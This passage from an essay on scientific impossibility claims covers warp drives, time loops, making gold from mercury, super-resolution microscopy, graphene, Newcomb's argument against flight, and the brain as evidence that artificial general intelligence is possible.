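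*Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (Bill Celmaster and Steve Rubin, November 2025) tests Lentz's claim by calculating the energy density directly, and finds regions where it is negative even for drifting observers. Lentz's formula doesn't solve the equation he started from, which the geometry was supposed to satisfy, and this led to a wrong sign in his energy calculation. A corrected version of the bubble also has negative energy. Lentz gave no exact formula for the bubble's source, so Celmaster and Rubin reconstructed it from a picture. Their results closely match his other graphs, and varying the details didn't change the conclusion.

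The slower-than-light designs are harder to dismiss, but they matter less here because, even if they work, they can't reach a star before light does. *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes* (Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron, February 2026) argues that the shell of Fuchs and colleagues doesn't satisfy Einstein's equations, because the pressure at its inner surface would have to be negative. The calculation assumes that clocks inside the shell run at the same rate as clocks far away. Clocks inside a massive shell run slower, so this objection looks mistaken.

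### Faults deeper than negative energy

Barzegar and colleagues list 37 errors in the warp-drive literature and argue that it has a more basic problem than negative energy. Designers nearly always choose a geometry first and then use Einstein's equations to calculate the matter it needs. The equations give an answer for any smooth enough geometry, so getting one is no evidence that the matter exists or that it would hold the bubble together. Barzegar and colleagues know of only one sound simulation that started with a specified material and let it evolve. In it, a slower-than-light Alcubierre bubble became unstable and collapsed.

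In the standard family of warp-drive geometries, the total energy a distant observer would infer is exactly zero. According to a theorem of general relativity, if all matter obeys the dominant energy condition, only empty, flat spacetime can have zero total energy. The dominant condition combines the weak energy condition with the requirement that energy never flows faster than light. Any warp bubble in the family curves spacetime, so it must violate the dominant condition.

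Physicists usually require that the complete state of the universe at one moment determines the rest of its history. In another theorem, Barzegar and colleagues argue that nobody could create a faster-than-light bubble of the standard kind without violating this requirement. But they define creating a bubble as bringing it from rest to a final speed that it then keeps, so it isn't clear that the theorem covers Alcubierre's trip, in which the bubble slows down and disappears at the destination.

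Some proposals don't meet the assumptions of these theorems. *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (Le, 2026) describes a faster-than-light drive, proposed by Huey, that uses thin membranes and satisfies the weak energy condition. The theorem of Santiago and colleagues doesn't apply because the membranes are neither smooth nor confined to a limited region. Because they are unconfined, they are also unlikely to be built. Barzegar and colleagues suggest another possible exception, a bubble in a universe that curves back on itself and so has no distant region where the flow could die out.

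### Steering from inside

A crew can't control an Alcubierre bubble that is moving faster than light. Suppose the bubble moves at twice light speed and the crew shines a lamp forwards. Near the ship, the light moves towards the front of the bubble at light speed. In the bubble wall, *f* decreases, so space carries the light forwards more slowly. Where *f* has dropped to one half, space carries the light at light speed. Adding the light's own speed gives twice light speed, the same as the bubble's, so the light gets no closer to the front. No other signal from the ship can get past that point either.

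Someone else would therefore have to prepare the bubble in advance, along the whole route. For a star 100 light years away, preparations starting from Earth would take at least a century, so the first traveller would gain nothing. Robert Low proved more generally that if matter obeys the dominant energy condition and its behaviour follows from equations of a standard well-behaved type, no decision made on Earth can get anything to the star sooner than light sent at the same time.

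Sergei Krasnikov proposed a way around the steering problem. A ship travels to the star slower than light, leaving a tube of altered space behind it. The crew can then return through the tube and arrive home soon after they left, by clocks on Earth. According to dos Santos Pereira, the tube also needs a large amount of negative energy in very thin layers.

Quantum effects may destroy a faster-than-light bubble in any case. Stefano Finazzi and colleagues calculated that radiation builds up at the front wall and that its energy density grows exponentially.

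### Chronology protection

If signals can travel faster than light in both directions, a reply can arrive before the original message was sent. Warp drives and wormholes raise the same problem. Alcubierre thought it would probably not be very hard to turn his warp drive into a spacetime geometry with loops in time. Two Krasnikov tubes side by side could also form such a loop.

Michael Morris, Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever showed how to turn a wormhole into a time machine, as a column in the science fiction magazine Analog reported. Suppose one end of the wormhole makes a fast round trip, during which 10 years pass at home but only 1 year passes for the travelling end. Seen through the wormhole, the clocks at the two ends still show the same time. Someone who enters the returned end in year 10 comes out of the other end in year 1.

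In 1992, Stephen Hawking proposed the chronology protection conjecture, which holds that the laws of physics always prevent time loops. A theorem supports it by showing that nobody can create a time loop within a limited region unless the weak energy condition fails or spacetime develops a singularity, a place where general relativity breaks down. Calculations also suggest that quantum fluctuations build up without limit just before a loop forms. Physicists would need a quantum theory of gravity, which they don't yet have, to know whether these fluctuations always prevent the loop.

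Even if Hawking's conjecture is correct, it might not rule out all faster-than-light travel. A single Krasnikov tube doesn't create a time loop, so physical law could allow one tube and prevent only a second that would complete a loop.

### How strong the prohibition is

Physicists have wrongly ruled out some properties of matter before. Morris and Thorne recall that physicists used to believe that pressure could never exceed a third of the energy density, until Yakov Zel'dovich found a counterexample in 1961. In the 1960s most physicists regarded the weak energy condition as "almost sacred", but Hawking's discovery that black holes evaporate forced them to accept exceptions. In 1988 Morris and Thorne said they wouldn't be extremely surprised if someone soon found a suitable material for a wormhole. Nobody has found one, and the quantum inequalities have since made one look much less likely.

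Conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine of the first kind, whatever it is made of. A faster-than-light ship is probably impossible too, but the case against warp drives and wormholes is much weaker and less general. It combines energy conditions that have known exceptions, quantum inequalities that physicists have proved only for some fields, and an unproved conjecture about time. Kaku can therefore rank faster-than-light travel as less impossible than perpetual motion without contradicting Hossenfelder, whose limit applies only to particles moving through space.

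## Making gold from other metals

In 1850 most chemists thought nobody could ever turn lead into gold, because both are elements and no chemist had seen one element change into another. Physicists have since made gold from mercury, bismuth and lead, so the chemists had not found a physical law against making gold from other metals. But the alchemists' methods still cannot work, and nobody has yet made gold for less than it sells for.

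### What alchemists thought metals were

*Alchemy by pure light* (Jowett, 2025) traces the search for a way to make gold at least as far back as Zosimos of Panopolis, around 300 CE. Many later alchemists hoped to make it with the philosopher's stone, supposedly a dense, waxy, red substance.

Lawrence Principe, a chemist and historian of science, explains in Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?* that alchemists did not know lead and gold were separate elements. They thought metals were compounds, which laboratory reactions could alter. In a common medieval version of the theory, every metal consisted of two principles, called mercury and sulphur after the substances they resembled. These combined underground in different proportions and degrees of purity, and gold was the best combination. Turning lead into gold therefore meant correcting the proportions and purity of the two principles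 in the lead.

Everyday experience supported this. Smelters got silver out of lead ore. Copper heated with charcoal and a certain ore turned into brass, which is yellow like gold. An iron bar left in the water of some copper mines slowly wasted away while copper built up in its place. Chemists now know that the lead ore already contained silver, that the ore used to make brass added zinc to the copper, and that copper dissolved in the mine water had changed places with the iron. Without a list of elements, people could reasonably see all three as one metal turning into another. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* suggests that lead's similar density to gold may also have encouraged the search, though gold is about 70 percent denser.

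The alchemists didn't fail for lack of skill. Isaac Newton and Robert Boyle practised alchemy, and Principe thinks a modern chemistry professor would happily hire some alchemists as laboratory technicians.

### What the chemistry of elements showed

In 1789 the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier defined an element as a substance that chemists had not managed to break down further. He listed 33 of them, including gold, lead and mercury. A chemist could dissolve gold in acid, turn it into a salt and recover the same weight of gold, and no treatment ever separated a metal into simpler ingredients. John Dalton's atomic theory of 1808 explained why. He proposed that each element has its own kind of atom, which nobody can create, destroy or change, and that chemical reactions only rearrange the atoms. Lead contains no gold atoms, so no chemical reaction could produce gold from it.

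The experiments showed only that no known acid, furnace or reagent could turn one metal into another, which was a narrower conclusion than Dalton's theory supported. Lavoisier's definition referred to the methods chemists had at the time, and he warned, correctly, that some of his elements might turn out to be compounds. His list included lime and magnesia, and in 1808 Humphry Davy used electric currents to extract two new metals from them, calcium and magnesium.

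Some chemists also suspected that the elements shared a common ingredient. In 1815 William Prout noticed that many atomic weights were close to whole multiples of hydrogen's and suggested that all the elements might be made of hydrogen. A chemist in 1850 therefore had excellent evidence that known chemistry could not make gold from other metals, but much weaker evidence that no other process could. Ruling out every process depended on Dalton's assumption that atoms never change, which scientists could then test only by chemistry.

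### Why no furnace could work

An atom has a small nucleus of protons and neutrons, with electrons around it. The number of protons determines which element the atom is. Gold has 79, mercury 80, lead 82 and bismuth 83. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these versions are called isotopes. Mercury-198, for example, has 80 protons and 118 neutrons.

Chemical reactions rearrange an atom's outer electrons but do not change its nucleus. They typically exchange a few electronvolts per atom (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through one volt). Changing a nucleus usually takes millions of electronvolts. For instance, a neutron needs about 9 million electronvolts (MeV) to knock another neutron out of mercury-198.

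An alchemist might hope that a few particles in a very hot furnace would reach that energy by chance. At 1,500 °C, the typical thermal energy *kT* is about 0.15 electronvolts. The chance that a particle has energy *E* falls off roughly as

e^(−*E*/*kT*) = e^(−9,000,000/0.15) ≈ e^(−59,000,000),

using the unrounded value of *kT*. That is about one in a number with 26 million digits. The Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms, a number with 51 digits, so a bigger furnace or a longer wait would make no difference.

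No chemical reagent can turn another metal into gold, so the philosopher's stone could not have worked if it acted as a chemical. Catalysts speed up reactions by giving electrons an easier way to rearrange, which leaves the nucleus unchanged. Positively charged nuclei also repel each other, and at chemical energies they never get close enough to react.

### Elements that change by themselves

In 1901 and 1902, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy studied the radioactive metal thorium in Montreal. They used ordinary chemistry to separate out a small, intensely radioactive residue, which they called thorium X. The residue lost half its radioactivity in about four days, and over the same period the purified thorium regained half of what it had lost. The thorium was evidently producing new thorium X continually. Since the two substances reacted differently, Rutherford and Soddy concluded that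 atoms of one element were turning into atoms of another. Soddy later recalled telling Rutherford that this was transmutation, and Rutherford begging him not to use the word in case people took them for alchemists.

Uranium also decays, in many steps, into lead. Chemists had known of uranium since 1789, and in every gram they had, about 25,000 uranium atoms were decaying each second. So nature contained an example of transmutation in 1850, but nobody had an instrument that could detect it. Asking whether nature contains an example is therefore of limited use, because the lack of a known one may only mean that nobody has noticed it.

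Nobody could control radioactive decay, which happens at its own rate. In 1919 Rutherford reported the first artificial transmutation. He passed alpha particles, the helium nuclei that some radioactive substances emit, through nitrogen gas. Tiny flashes appeared on a screen beyond the alpha particles' range, and he identified the particles causing them as hydrogen nuclei, or protons. He concluded that the protons came from nitrogen nuclei that the alpha particles had broken up.

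Patrick Blackett photographed nitrogen turning into oxygen in 1925. His pictures showed more than 400,000 tracks of alpha particles, and in eight of them the particle had entered a nitrogen nucleus and a proton had come out. Nitrogen has 7 protons and an alpha particle has 2, so the nucleus left behind had 8, which made it oxygen.

### Gold from mercury, bismuth and lead

Alpha particles are poorly suited to making gold, because the 80 or so protons in a heavy nucleus repel them strongly. Neutrons have no charge, so they can enter the nucleus easily. In 1940 physicists at Harvard bombarded mercury with fast neutrons from a particle accelerator called a cyclotron, and Sherr, Bainbridge and Anderson published the results in 1941.

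According to IFLScience, their gold was radioactive and so would not have lasted. They probably made some stable gold as well. *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors* (Parisi and Azad, 2026) credits the same experiment with the first observation of mercury-198 losing a neutron. This leaves mercury-197, which decays into stable gold. The two accounts are compatible because physicists could detect a tiny amount of radioactive gold by its radiation, while stable gold emits none.

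In 1980 a team at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory fired carbon and neon nuclei at bismuth foils at nearly the speed of light. Some collisions knocked four protons and between 6 and 15 neutrons out of a bismuth nucleus, leaving gold. The team chose bismuth over lead because bismuth has only one stable isotope, which made the gold easier to separate. They found radioactive gold by measuring its decay over the following year. They presumably made some stable gold too, but too little to detect.

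Running the accelerator cost about $5,000 an hour, and the experiment took about a day. Glenn Seaborg, the study's senior author, estimated that gold made this way would cost more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce. The market price was then about $560. By these figures, the team made less than 4 billionths of a gram.

CERN turned lead into gold between 2002 and 2004 in an accelerator called the SPS, Gibney (2025) reports. In 2025 the team running CERN's ALICE detector published a measurement of the same change in the newer Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which accelerates lead nuclei to 99.999993 percent of the speed of light. Two of these nuclei usually miss each other, but at this speed the strong electric field of each acts on the other like a short, intense pulse of light. The pulse can make the nucleus vibrate violently enough to throw off a few protons and neutrons. If it loses three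 protons, it becomes gold.

The ALICE team detected the gold indirectly, by counting the protons and neutrons that flew off and working out from them how many lead nuclei had become gold. At its peak the collider makes about 89,000 gold nuclei a second at ALICE. At that rate, it would take about a billion years to make a gram. From 2015 to 2018 its four main experiments made about 86 billion gold nuclei, with a total mass of 29 trillionths of a gram.

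The gold lasts for tens of milliseconds at most before it hits the collider's beam pipe or other equipment and breaks apart. Most of it would otherwise decay within minutes, because a lead nucleus must lose eight neutrons as well as three protons to become the stable isotope, which is very unlikely. Jowett, who works on the collider's beams, says the purified lead CERN uses costs more by weight than gold.

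### Gold from a fusion power plant

David Morrissey, one of the Berkeley physicists, says that the energy and money spent on making gold "will always far exceed the output of gold atoms". He is very likely right about particle accelerators, because accelerating particles is expensive and most of them never make gold. But fusion power plants, if anyone can build them, would produce enormous numbers of fast neutrons as a by-product of generating electricity.

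In *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons*, Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi (2025) propose using neutrons from nuclear fusion to make gold. All three work for Marathon Fusion, a San Francisco start-up that would profit if the idea succeeded. Their plant would fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy isotopes of hydrogen, and each fusion would release a neutron with 14.1 MeV of energy.

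1. The neutron hits a nucleus of mercury-198 and knocks out another neutron. Both neutrons fly off, leaving mercury-197. Neutrons from ordinary nuclear reactors rarely have the 9 MeV this takes.
2. Mercury-197 is unstable. Its nucleus absorbs one of the atom's own electrons, which turns a proton into a neutron and reduces the number of protons from 80 to 79. Half of any sample decays in this way every 64 hours.
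3. The result is gold-197, the only stable isotope of gold. Because gold is a different element from mercury, the plant can separate it by chemical means.

The plant would need a reaction like the first one even if it made no gold. Tritium is so scarce that a fusion plant has to make its own by letting neutrons hit lithium. Each fusion uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can make at most one replacement. Some neutrons are always lost, so the plant has to multiply them. Designers usually plan to use beryllium, lead or lithium for this, but mercury-198 also turns one fast neutron into two.

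In a computer simulation of a plant with 1.5 gigawatts of thermal power, the mercury produced 2,953 kilograms of gold a year, or about 2 tonnes per gigawatt. A rough check suggests this is plausible. A one-gigawatt plant would release about 1.1 × 10²⁸ fusion neutrons a year, and 2 tonnes of gold contain 6.1 × 10²⁷ atoms, so the plant would have to make about 55 gold atoms for every 100 fusions. Rutkowski and colleagues estimate that a plant needs at least 20 multiplying reactions per 100 fusions to replace the tritium it uses, and that simplified designs can reach 85.

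At $100,000 a kilogram, the gold would bring in about $200 million a year per gigawatt, compared with $175 million for the electricity. Ahmed Diallo, a plasma physicist at a US national laboratory, told reporters that the proposal "looks great on paper", according to ITC.ua.

No one has built such a plant, or any other commercial fusion power plant. Even if fusion worked, the mercury would be a serious obstacle. The simulated plant holds 622 tonnes of mercury-198, an isotope that makes up only a tenth of natural mercury. Filling one plant would require processing more than 6,000 tonnes of mercury, more than the US Department of Defense has stockpiled, and an international convention bans new mercury mines. Rutkowski and colleagues think that more compact types of fusion reactor could need less than 6 tonnes of mercury-198. Researchers have separated mercury isotopes before, but not on this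 scale. Engineers would also need structural materials that can withstand hot liquid mercury and lithium.

The gold would also be slightly radioactive at first, because it would contain a little gold-195, which has a half-life of 186 days. US rules would class it as radioactive for transport for about 14 years, and an ounce of it would be more radioactive than a banana for about 18. Rutkowski and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, since most gold sits in storage and purer mercury would shorten the wait. But they appear to calculate the plant's value as if the gold were sold in the year it is made. At the 8 percent discount rate they use, waiting 14 years to sell the gold would cut its present value by about two-thirds.

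Parisi and Azad, who also work for Marathon, extended the idea in April 2026 to mercury's heavier isotopes, which can lose one neutron after another until they become mercury-197. In existing designs that hold the fuel with magnets, this would take longer than the plant's lifetime. With a hundred times as many neutrons passing through each square centimetre, each step would take about two years on average, and 93 percent of a batch of natural mercury would become gold within 30 years. The plant would need only about 4 tonnes of mercury instead of 400. Parisi and Azad hope that reactors which fuse small pellets of fuel in rapid bursts could supply neutrons this densely, but nobody has built a power plant of that kind either.

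Parisi and Azad calculate that the world's extractable mercury would be worth about $174 trillion as raw material for gold, assuming the price of gold stayed at $175,000 a kilogram. But turning all that mercury into gold would produce about 400 times as much as the world's mines do in a year, and the price would collapse long before then.

On 21 October 2026 Marathon Fusion (2026) announced that in September it had used fusion neutrons to turn mercury into stable gold, at ten times CERN's record. It said it had reduced alchemy to "a series of difficult but tractable engineering problems". EconoTimes' *Marathon Fusion Claims Mercury-to-Gold Test, but Gives No Yield* (2026) points out that the company didn't disclose how much gold it had made or which of CERN's figures it had beaten.

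The claim is easy to believe, because physicists observed the same reaction at Harvard in 1941, but it doesn't bring cheap gold much closer. If Marathon meant ten times the peak rate at ALICE, it would make about 9 billionths of a gram a year. According to EconoTimes, the company is building a reactor with one kilowatt of fusion power. Even if it ran all year and achieved the simulated yield, it would make 2 grams of gold, worth about $350.

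### "Never", worded three ways

Suppose a chemist in 1850 had predicted that people would never make gold from another metal. Whether that prediction was wrong depends on what the chemist meant.

If the chemist meant that nobody would ever change any element into another, the forecast failed in 1919. The evidence in 1850 came only from methods that chemists had tried, so it could not support a forecast about every method anyone might ever invent.

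The forecast that nobody would make gold by chemical means has held up, and there are much better reasons to believe it now than in 1850, because physicists can explain why every chemical method must fail, including those nobody has tried. But the forecast holds only if "chemical" means rearranging electrons without changing nuclei, and nobody could have made that distinction before Rutherford discovered the nucleus in 1911. Davy had made electricity one of the chemist's tools, and a cyclotron uses electric fields to accelerate particles, so a chemist who made the forecast and counted every electrical method as chemical would have been wrong by 1940.

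As of December 2026, nobody has made gold from other metals at a profit, but no law of nature rules it out. Making a gram of gold from mercury-198 takes at least 9 MeV for each of 3 × 10²¹ atoms, or about 1,200 kilowatt-hours. At the electricity price Rutkowski and colleagues assume, that much energy costs about $60, while a gram of gold sells for about $175, so energy conservation does not rule out a profit. Gold-making is so expensive because every method tried so far wastes nearly all the energy it uses. The Wigner Research Centre for Physics, in Hungary, considers transmutation far too costly for industry, which is true of present methods.

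The profit forecast also depends on factors outside physics, such as the price of gold, which has risen about tenfold since the Berkeley experiment, to more than $5,000 an ounce. Large-scale production would lower the price, and Euronews' *Turning mercury into gold?* (2026) raises the possibility that laboratory gold could undercut mined gold as laboratory diamonds have undercut mined ones. One plant wouldn't have that effect, since 2 tonnes a year is about 0.05 percent of what the world's mines produce. However many years pass without a profitable plant, a later one could still prove the forecast wrong.

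## Limits that were real but narrower than believed

The chemists of 1850 had a good argument that chemistry could not make gold, but it did not rule out other methods. People have made similar mistakes with much better arguments. Physicists knew why light microscopes blur fine detail and had a theorem about crystals one atom thick. The astronomer Simon Newcomb had a sound geometrical argument about flying machines. The physics in all three arguments still holds, yet microscopes now show finer detail, laboratories handle one-atom-thick crystals every day, and people fly.

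### The light microscope

Because light is a wave, even a perfect lens focuses it to a small spot and not to a point. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe worked out how far apart two objects must be for a microscope to show them separately. For light of wavelength *λ*, the minimum distance is

*d* = *λ* / (2 NA).

NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. A very good lens has a numerical aperture of about 1.4, so for green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm) the limit is 550/2.8, or about 196 nm. That is about a fifth of the length of a common gut bacterium, and most viruses are smaller than this limit. Better lenses can't help much, because the numerical aperture can't exceed the refractive index of the liquid between the lens and the sample, which is usually about 1.5.

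In his 1901 magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?*, Newcomb wrote that the nature of light limited the microscope and that no process at all could reveal a single molecule.

Scientists later found ways around Abbe's limit, but these had drawbacks. Electrons have much shorter wavelengths than light, but electron microscopes work badly on living cells. In 1992 Eric Betzig and a colleague resolved details of about 20 nm by shining light through a tiny hole held almost against the sample, a method that works only on surfaces. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (2014) describes how Betzig, Stefan Hell and W. E. Moerner eventually made such fine detail visible with ordinary lenses.

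Biologists often label the proteins they want to see with fluorescent molecules, which absorb light and emit light of a longer wavelength a few nanoseconds later. In an ordinary microscope, all the molecules in the focused spot glow together, and their images merge. Sahl and Hell (2019), in *High-Resolution 3D Light Microscopy with STED and RESOLFT*, explain that Hell stopped trying to shrink the spot and looked for a way to keep most of the molecules in it dark. He published the method, stimulated-emission depletion (STED), with Jan Wichmann in 1994 and demonstrated it in 2000.

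1. A laser excites the molecules in a spot about 200 nm wide.
2. A second beam, shaped like a ring with a dark centre, makes the excited molecules drop back to their lowest energy state before they can fluoresce.
3. Only the molecules near the dark centre still glow, and a detector records their light.
4. The microscope moves both beams along and repeats the process until it has covered the sample.

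The ring is also subject to Abbe's limit, so its dark centre has no sharp edge. If the second beam dimmed the molecules only in proportion to its intensity, the method would gain nothing, as *What is superresolution microscopy?* (2014) points out. But above a certain intensity *I*ₛ the beam turns molecules off almost completely, and making it brighter extends this dark region towards the centre. If *I* is the intensity at the brightest part of the ring, the glowing region has a width of about

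*d* = *λ* / (2 NA √(1 + *I*/*I*ₛ)).

With the second beam off, this formula reduces to Abbe's. If *I* is 100 times *I*ₛ, the 196 nm shrinks to about 20 nm. The formula sets no lower limit, but intense light can damage living tissue, and Sahl and Hell note that the method can't separate anything smaller than a molecule.

Single-molecule methods instead calculate the position of each molecule from its blurred camera image. Moerner detected a single molecule in 1989, and in 1997 he found fluorescent proteins that he could switch back on with light. In 2006 Betzig and his colleagues used a related protein to switch on a few molecules at a time, so far apart that their blurred images didn't overlap. When only one molecule produces a blur, the molecule must lie at its centre. A computer can locate that centre to within about *d*/√*N*, where *d* is Abbe's limit and *N* is the number of photons the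 camera has caught. With 100 photons, the error is about a tenth of Abbe's limit. The microscope then bleaches these molecules, switches on a few others, and builds up a picture from their positions. The molecules must also be densely packed along the structure, because locating them precisely doesn't reveal detail in the gaps between them.

Sahl and Hell put the usual resolution of STED at 20 to 40 nm. It has reached 2.4 nm on fluorescent defects in diamond, using 775 nm light. A newer method, MINFLUX, locates a molecule by moving a ring-shaped beam until the molecule is faintest, which means it is at the beam's dark centre. In 2024 Sahl and colleagues used MINFLUX to measure distances of 1 nm within molecules, according to *Super-resolution microscopy*. Everyday results are less precise. *On‐Target Photoassembly of Pyronin Dyes for Super‐Resolution Microscopy* gives errors of a few nanometres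 for commercial MINFLUX microscopes, and Marin and Ries (2025) warn in *Evaluating MINFLUX experimental performance in silico* that real performance can be much worse than the ideal.

Abbe's limit still applies to focusing, and a microscope that collects light from all the molecules at once still blurs them together. The new methods dropped the assumption that all the molecules in a spot must emit light at the same time. That assumption concerns the sample, so studying lenses could not have revealed it.

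### Crystals one atom thick

Physicists had a more formal argument against two-dimensional crystals. In a perfect crystal, you can use the position of one atom to find another, however far away it is. Heat makes the atoms vibrate, so the spacing between neighbours is never quite regular, and the errors accumulate with distance. The errors largely average out in a three-dimensional crystal because so many routes connect each atom to distant ones, but a flat sheet has too few routes for this to happen.

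In the 1930s Rudolf Peierls and Lev Landau calculated that at any temperature above absolute zero, the errors in a large enough sheet would exceed the distance between neighbouring atoms. The mean-square error grows as

⟨*u*²⟩ ∝ *T* ln(*L*/*a*),

where *T* is the temperature, *L* the width of the sheet and *a* the spacing of the atoms. In the 1960s, Pierre Hohenberg, David Mermin and Herbert Wagner turned related arguments about superfluids and magnets into rigorous proofs. Mermin then extended them to crystals, according to Halperin (2018), in *On the Hohenberg-Mermin-Wagner theorem and its limitations*. Physicists often call the whole group of results the Mermin-Wagner theorem.

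Experiments seemed to support this. Thin films melt at lower temperatures as they get thinner, and most break up into islands while still dozens of atoms thick. *Electronic properties of graphene* (2012) notes that physicists loosely interpreted the theorem to mean that two-dimensional crystals cannot exist in nature.

In 2004 Andre Geim, Konstantin Novoselov and their colleagues isolated graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, by repeatedly peeling graphite with adhesive tape. *The rise of graphene* reports that other groups had tried similar methods but found only flakes at least 20 layers thick. Nobody had found graphene before partly because single layers are hard to spot. They are extremely rare among thousands of thicker flakes. They show up under an ordinary microscope if they lie on silicon with a 300 nm oxide coating, but a coating only 5 percent thicker can make them invisible.

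The theorem applies to infinite sheets, and the logarithm in the formula grows very slowly. Each doubling of the width adds the same small amount to the mean-square error, and there are only about 20 doublings between a micrometre and a metre. If graphene could vibrate only within its own plane, its stiffness implies that atoms at opposite ends of a flake a tenth of a millimetre wide would be out of place by about 0.01 nm at room temperature, compared with the 0.14 nm between neighbouring atoms. The theorem can be even less restrictive for superconductors. *Physical limitations of the Hohenberg-Mermin-Wagner theorem* (2021) calculates that a single-layer superconductor would have to be about a million times wider than the observable universe before the theorem ruled out superconductivity at 100 kelvin.

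Even in an infinite sheet, the theorem rules out only perfect order in the atoms' positions. Halperin explains that this order can fade gradually with distance, while the directions of the bonds between atoms stay aligned throughout.

Real graphene can also bend. In *The structure of suspended graphene sheets*, Meyer, Geim and colleagues hung graphene across a tiny metal frame and found ripples about 1 nm high. They point out that the theory forbids perfect crystals in two-dimensional space but allows nearly perfect two-dimensional crystals in three-dimensional space. The interaction between bending and stretching can stabilise the sheet, though the researchers wanted more work on how the ripples form.

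Geim and Novoselov offer another explanation, compatible with this one. Their sheets formed inside graphite, where neighbouring layers held them in place, and carbon bonds are so strong that heat rarely creates defects once a sheet is out. The thin-film experiments had shown that a single layer was hard to *grow* on its own, and peeling avoided that problem.

### Newcomb's flying machine

Newcomb's main objection to flying machines was geometrical. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a machine, its volume and therefore its weight increase eightfold, but its wing area increases only fourfold. Each square metre of wing must then support twice the weight. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flying machine would be built by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He took flying animals as evidence, because most are small and the largest, such as the condor,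 weigh much less than a person.

Newcomb repeated the argument in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, in an essay reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. By then he had read a reply from Alexander Graham Bell, who pointed out that a designer could combine many small machines instead of enlarging one. Newcomb agreed that his law covered only machines of the same design, but doubted that combining small machines would be useful.

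The law leaves out speed. The lift on a wing is proportional to its area and to the square of its speed, so for a machine of length *L* moving at speed *v*,

lift ∝ *L*²*v*², weight ∝ *L*³.

The two balance if *v* increases as √*L*. A machine twice as long must fly 41 percent faster, and if its design is otherwise unchanged, its engine needs 41 percent more power for each kilogram of the machine. Geometry therefore makes large aircraft harder to build, but it sets a maximum size only if engines can't improve. Each square metre of a jumbo jet's wing carries about a hundred times as much weight as the Wrights' did, so the jet has to fly much faster to stay up.

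Newcomb knew that a fast enough wing could lift any weight. He objected that engines and propellers would be too heavy or too weak, and that nobody could land safely at several hundred feet per second. In 1901 he had written that carrying even one man would require some new metal or new force. A sheet of the metal 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would have to weigh no more than a ton, yet be as stiff as a board. An aluminium sheet of that size nearly meets the weight requirement, but it would sag.

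Instead of a stiff sheet, the Wrights used cloth stretched over wooden frames, and they braced two wings together with struts and wires, much as engineers brace a bridge. Their petrol engine weighed roughly 80 kilograms and produced about 12 horsepower. Newcomb had imagined a wing of 100 square feet, which needs a very high speed to lift a man. The Wrights' wings had about five times that area, so their machine could fly slowly enough to land. The telegram quoted in *The Achievement of Flight* gives its speed as 31 miles an hour.

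Newcomb limited his claim to "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force", and he allowed that some great discovery might change the answer. But even this claim was false, because the Wrights used only known materials and a known kind of engine. He treated the engines and structures he knew as the best that anyone could make from existing materials, and he considered his demonstration as complete as that of any physical fact. He also compared flight to squaring the circle, but the proof that the circle can't be squared covers every construction with the permitted tools, and he had considered only a few designs for flying machines.

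### Three different errors

People who thought Abbe had ruled out sharper light microscopes were relying on an unstated assumption. This kind of error is the hardest to detect, because the calculation is correct and the assumption isn't written down. Hell and Wichmann published a way around the limit 121 years after Abbe published it. A critic can look for such assumptions by asking what the calculation leaves out, as Abbe's left out the behaviour of the molecules.

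The mistake about graphene was to apply a theorem about an idealised case to a real object. Like any no-go theorem, Mermin's has stated assumptions, and one is that the sheet is infinite. Many theorems about infinite systems also describe large finite ones very well, so someone has to calculate how large a real sheet must be before the effect matters. For graphene, that size is far larger than any flake in a laboratory.

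Newcomb mistook the limits of his era's technology for physical law. His square-cube scaling came from geometry, but his conclusion also depended on the weight and power of engines, which change whenever someone builds a better one. Someone who argues this way can be right that people can't build a machine today, though Newcomb wasn't, and still have given no reason to expect that they never will.

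## The brain as evidence that AGI is possible, and the objection from complex systems

Long before the first airplane flight in 1903, birds showed that no law of nature stops a heavier-than-air body from flying. People who think AGI is possible make the same kind of argument from the human brain. Most of those who reject this argument say that the brain isn't what makes people intelligent, or that it does something no machine could do. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith accept that the mind is physical but still hold that AGI is mathematically impossible.

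### The existence argument

The existence argument has three premises.

1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. Their intelligence is the work of the brain, a physical organ that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts.
3. No known law of nature confines general intelligence to tissue that evolved.

If all three are true, no known law rules out a machine with general intelligence.

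The brain by itself shows only that physics permits general intelligence in some arrangement of matter. Extending this to machines requires the premise that physical law doesn't treat evolved tissue differently from other matter. Refuting that premise would require a well-tested law that does, and physics has none. Some chemists once thought that only living things could make the compounds found in living things, but in 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, in a laboratory.

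The brain is in one respect better evidence for AGI than birds were for aeroplanes. Birds weigh much less than a machine that carries a person, and Newcomb used this to argue that large machines couldn't fly. AGI has no such gap, because the brain already does the tasks that the machine would have to do. But an aeroplane designer could watch a wing and measure its lift, while nobody yet knows how the brain produces general intelligence.

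Nature contains no perpetual motion machine. An animal that needed no food would have an enormous advantage over its rivals, yet evolution has not produced one in more than three billion years.

The existence argument doesn't show when AGI might be built, whether present methods will work, or whether anyone will be able to afford the machine. The Sun has run on nuclear fusion for about 4.6 billion years, yet nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant. In a 2012 essay published by the Oxford Martin School, David Deutsch wrote that research on AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, but that AGI must still be possible.

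### People who reject a premise

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are truly general. This doesn't affect the argument, since AGI only has to match humans.

Dualists hold that the mind, or part of it, is not physical. In 1637 René Descartes argued that no machine could arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can, and he attributed this ability to an immaterial soul. If he was right, the brain is not the source of human intelligence, so it is not evidence that a machine could be intelligent.

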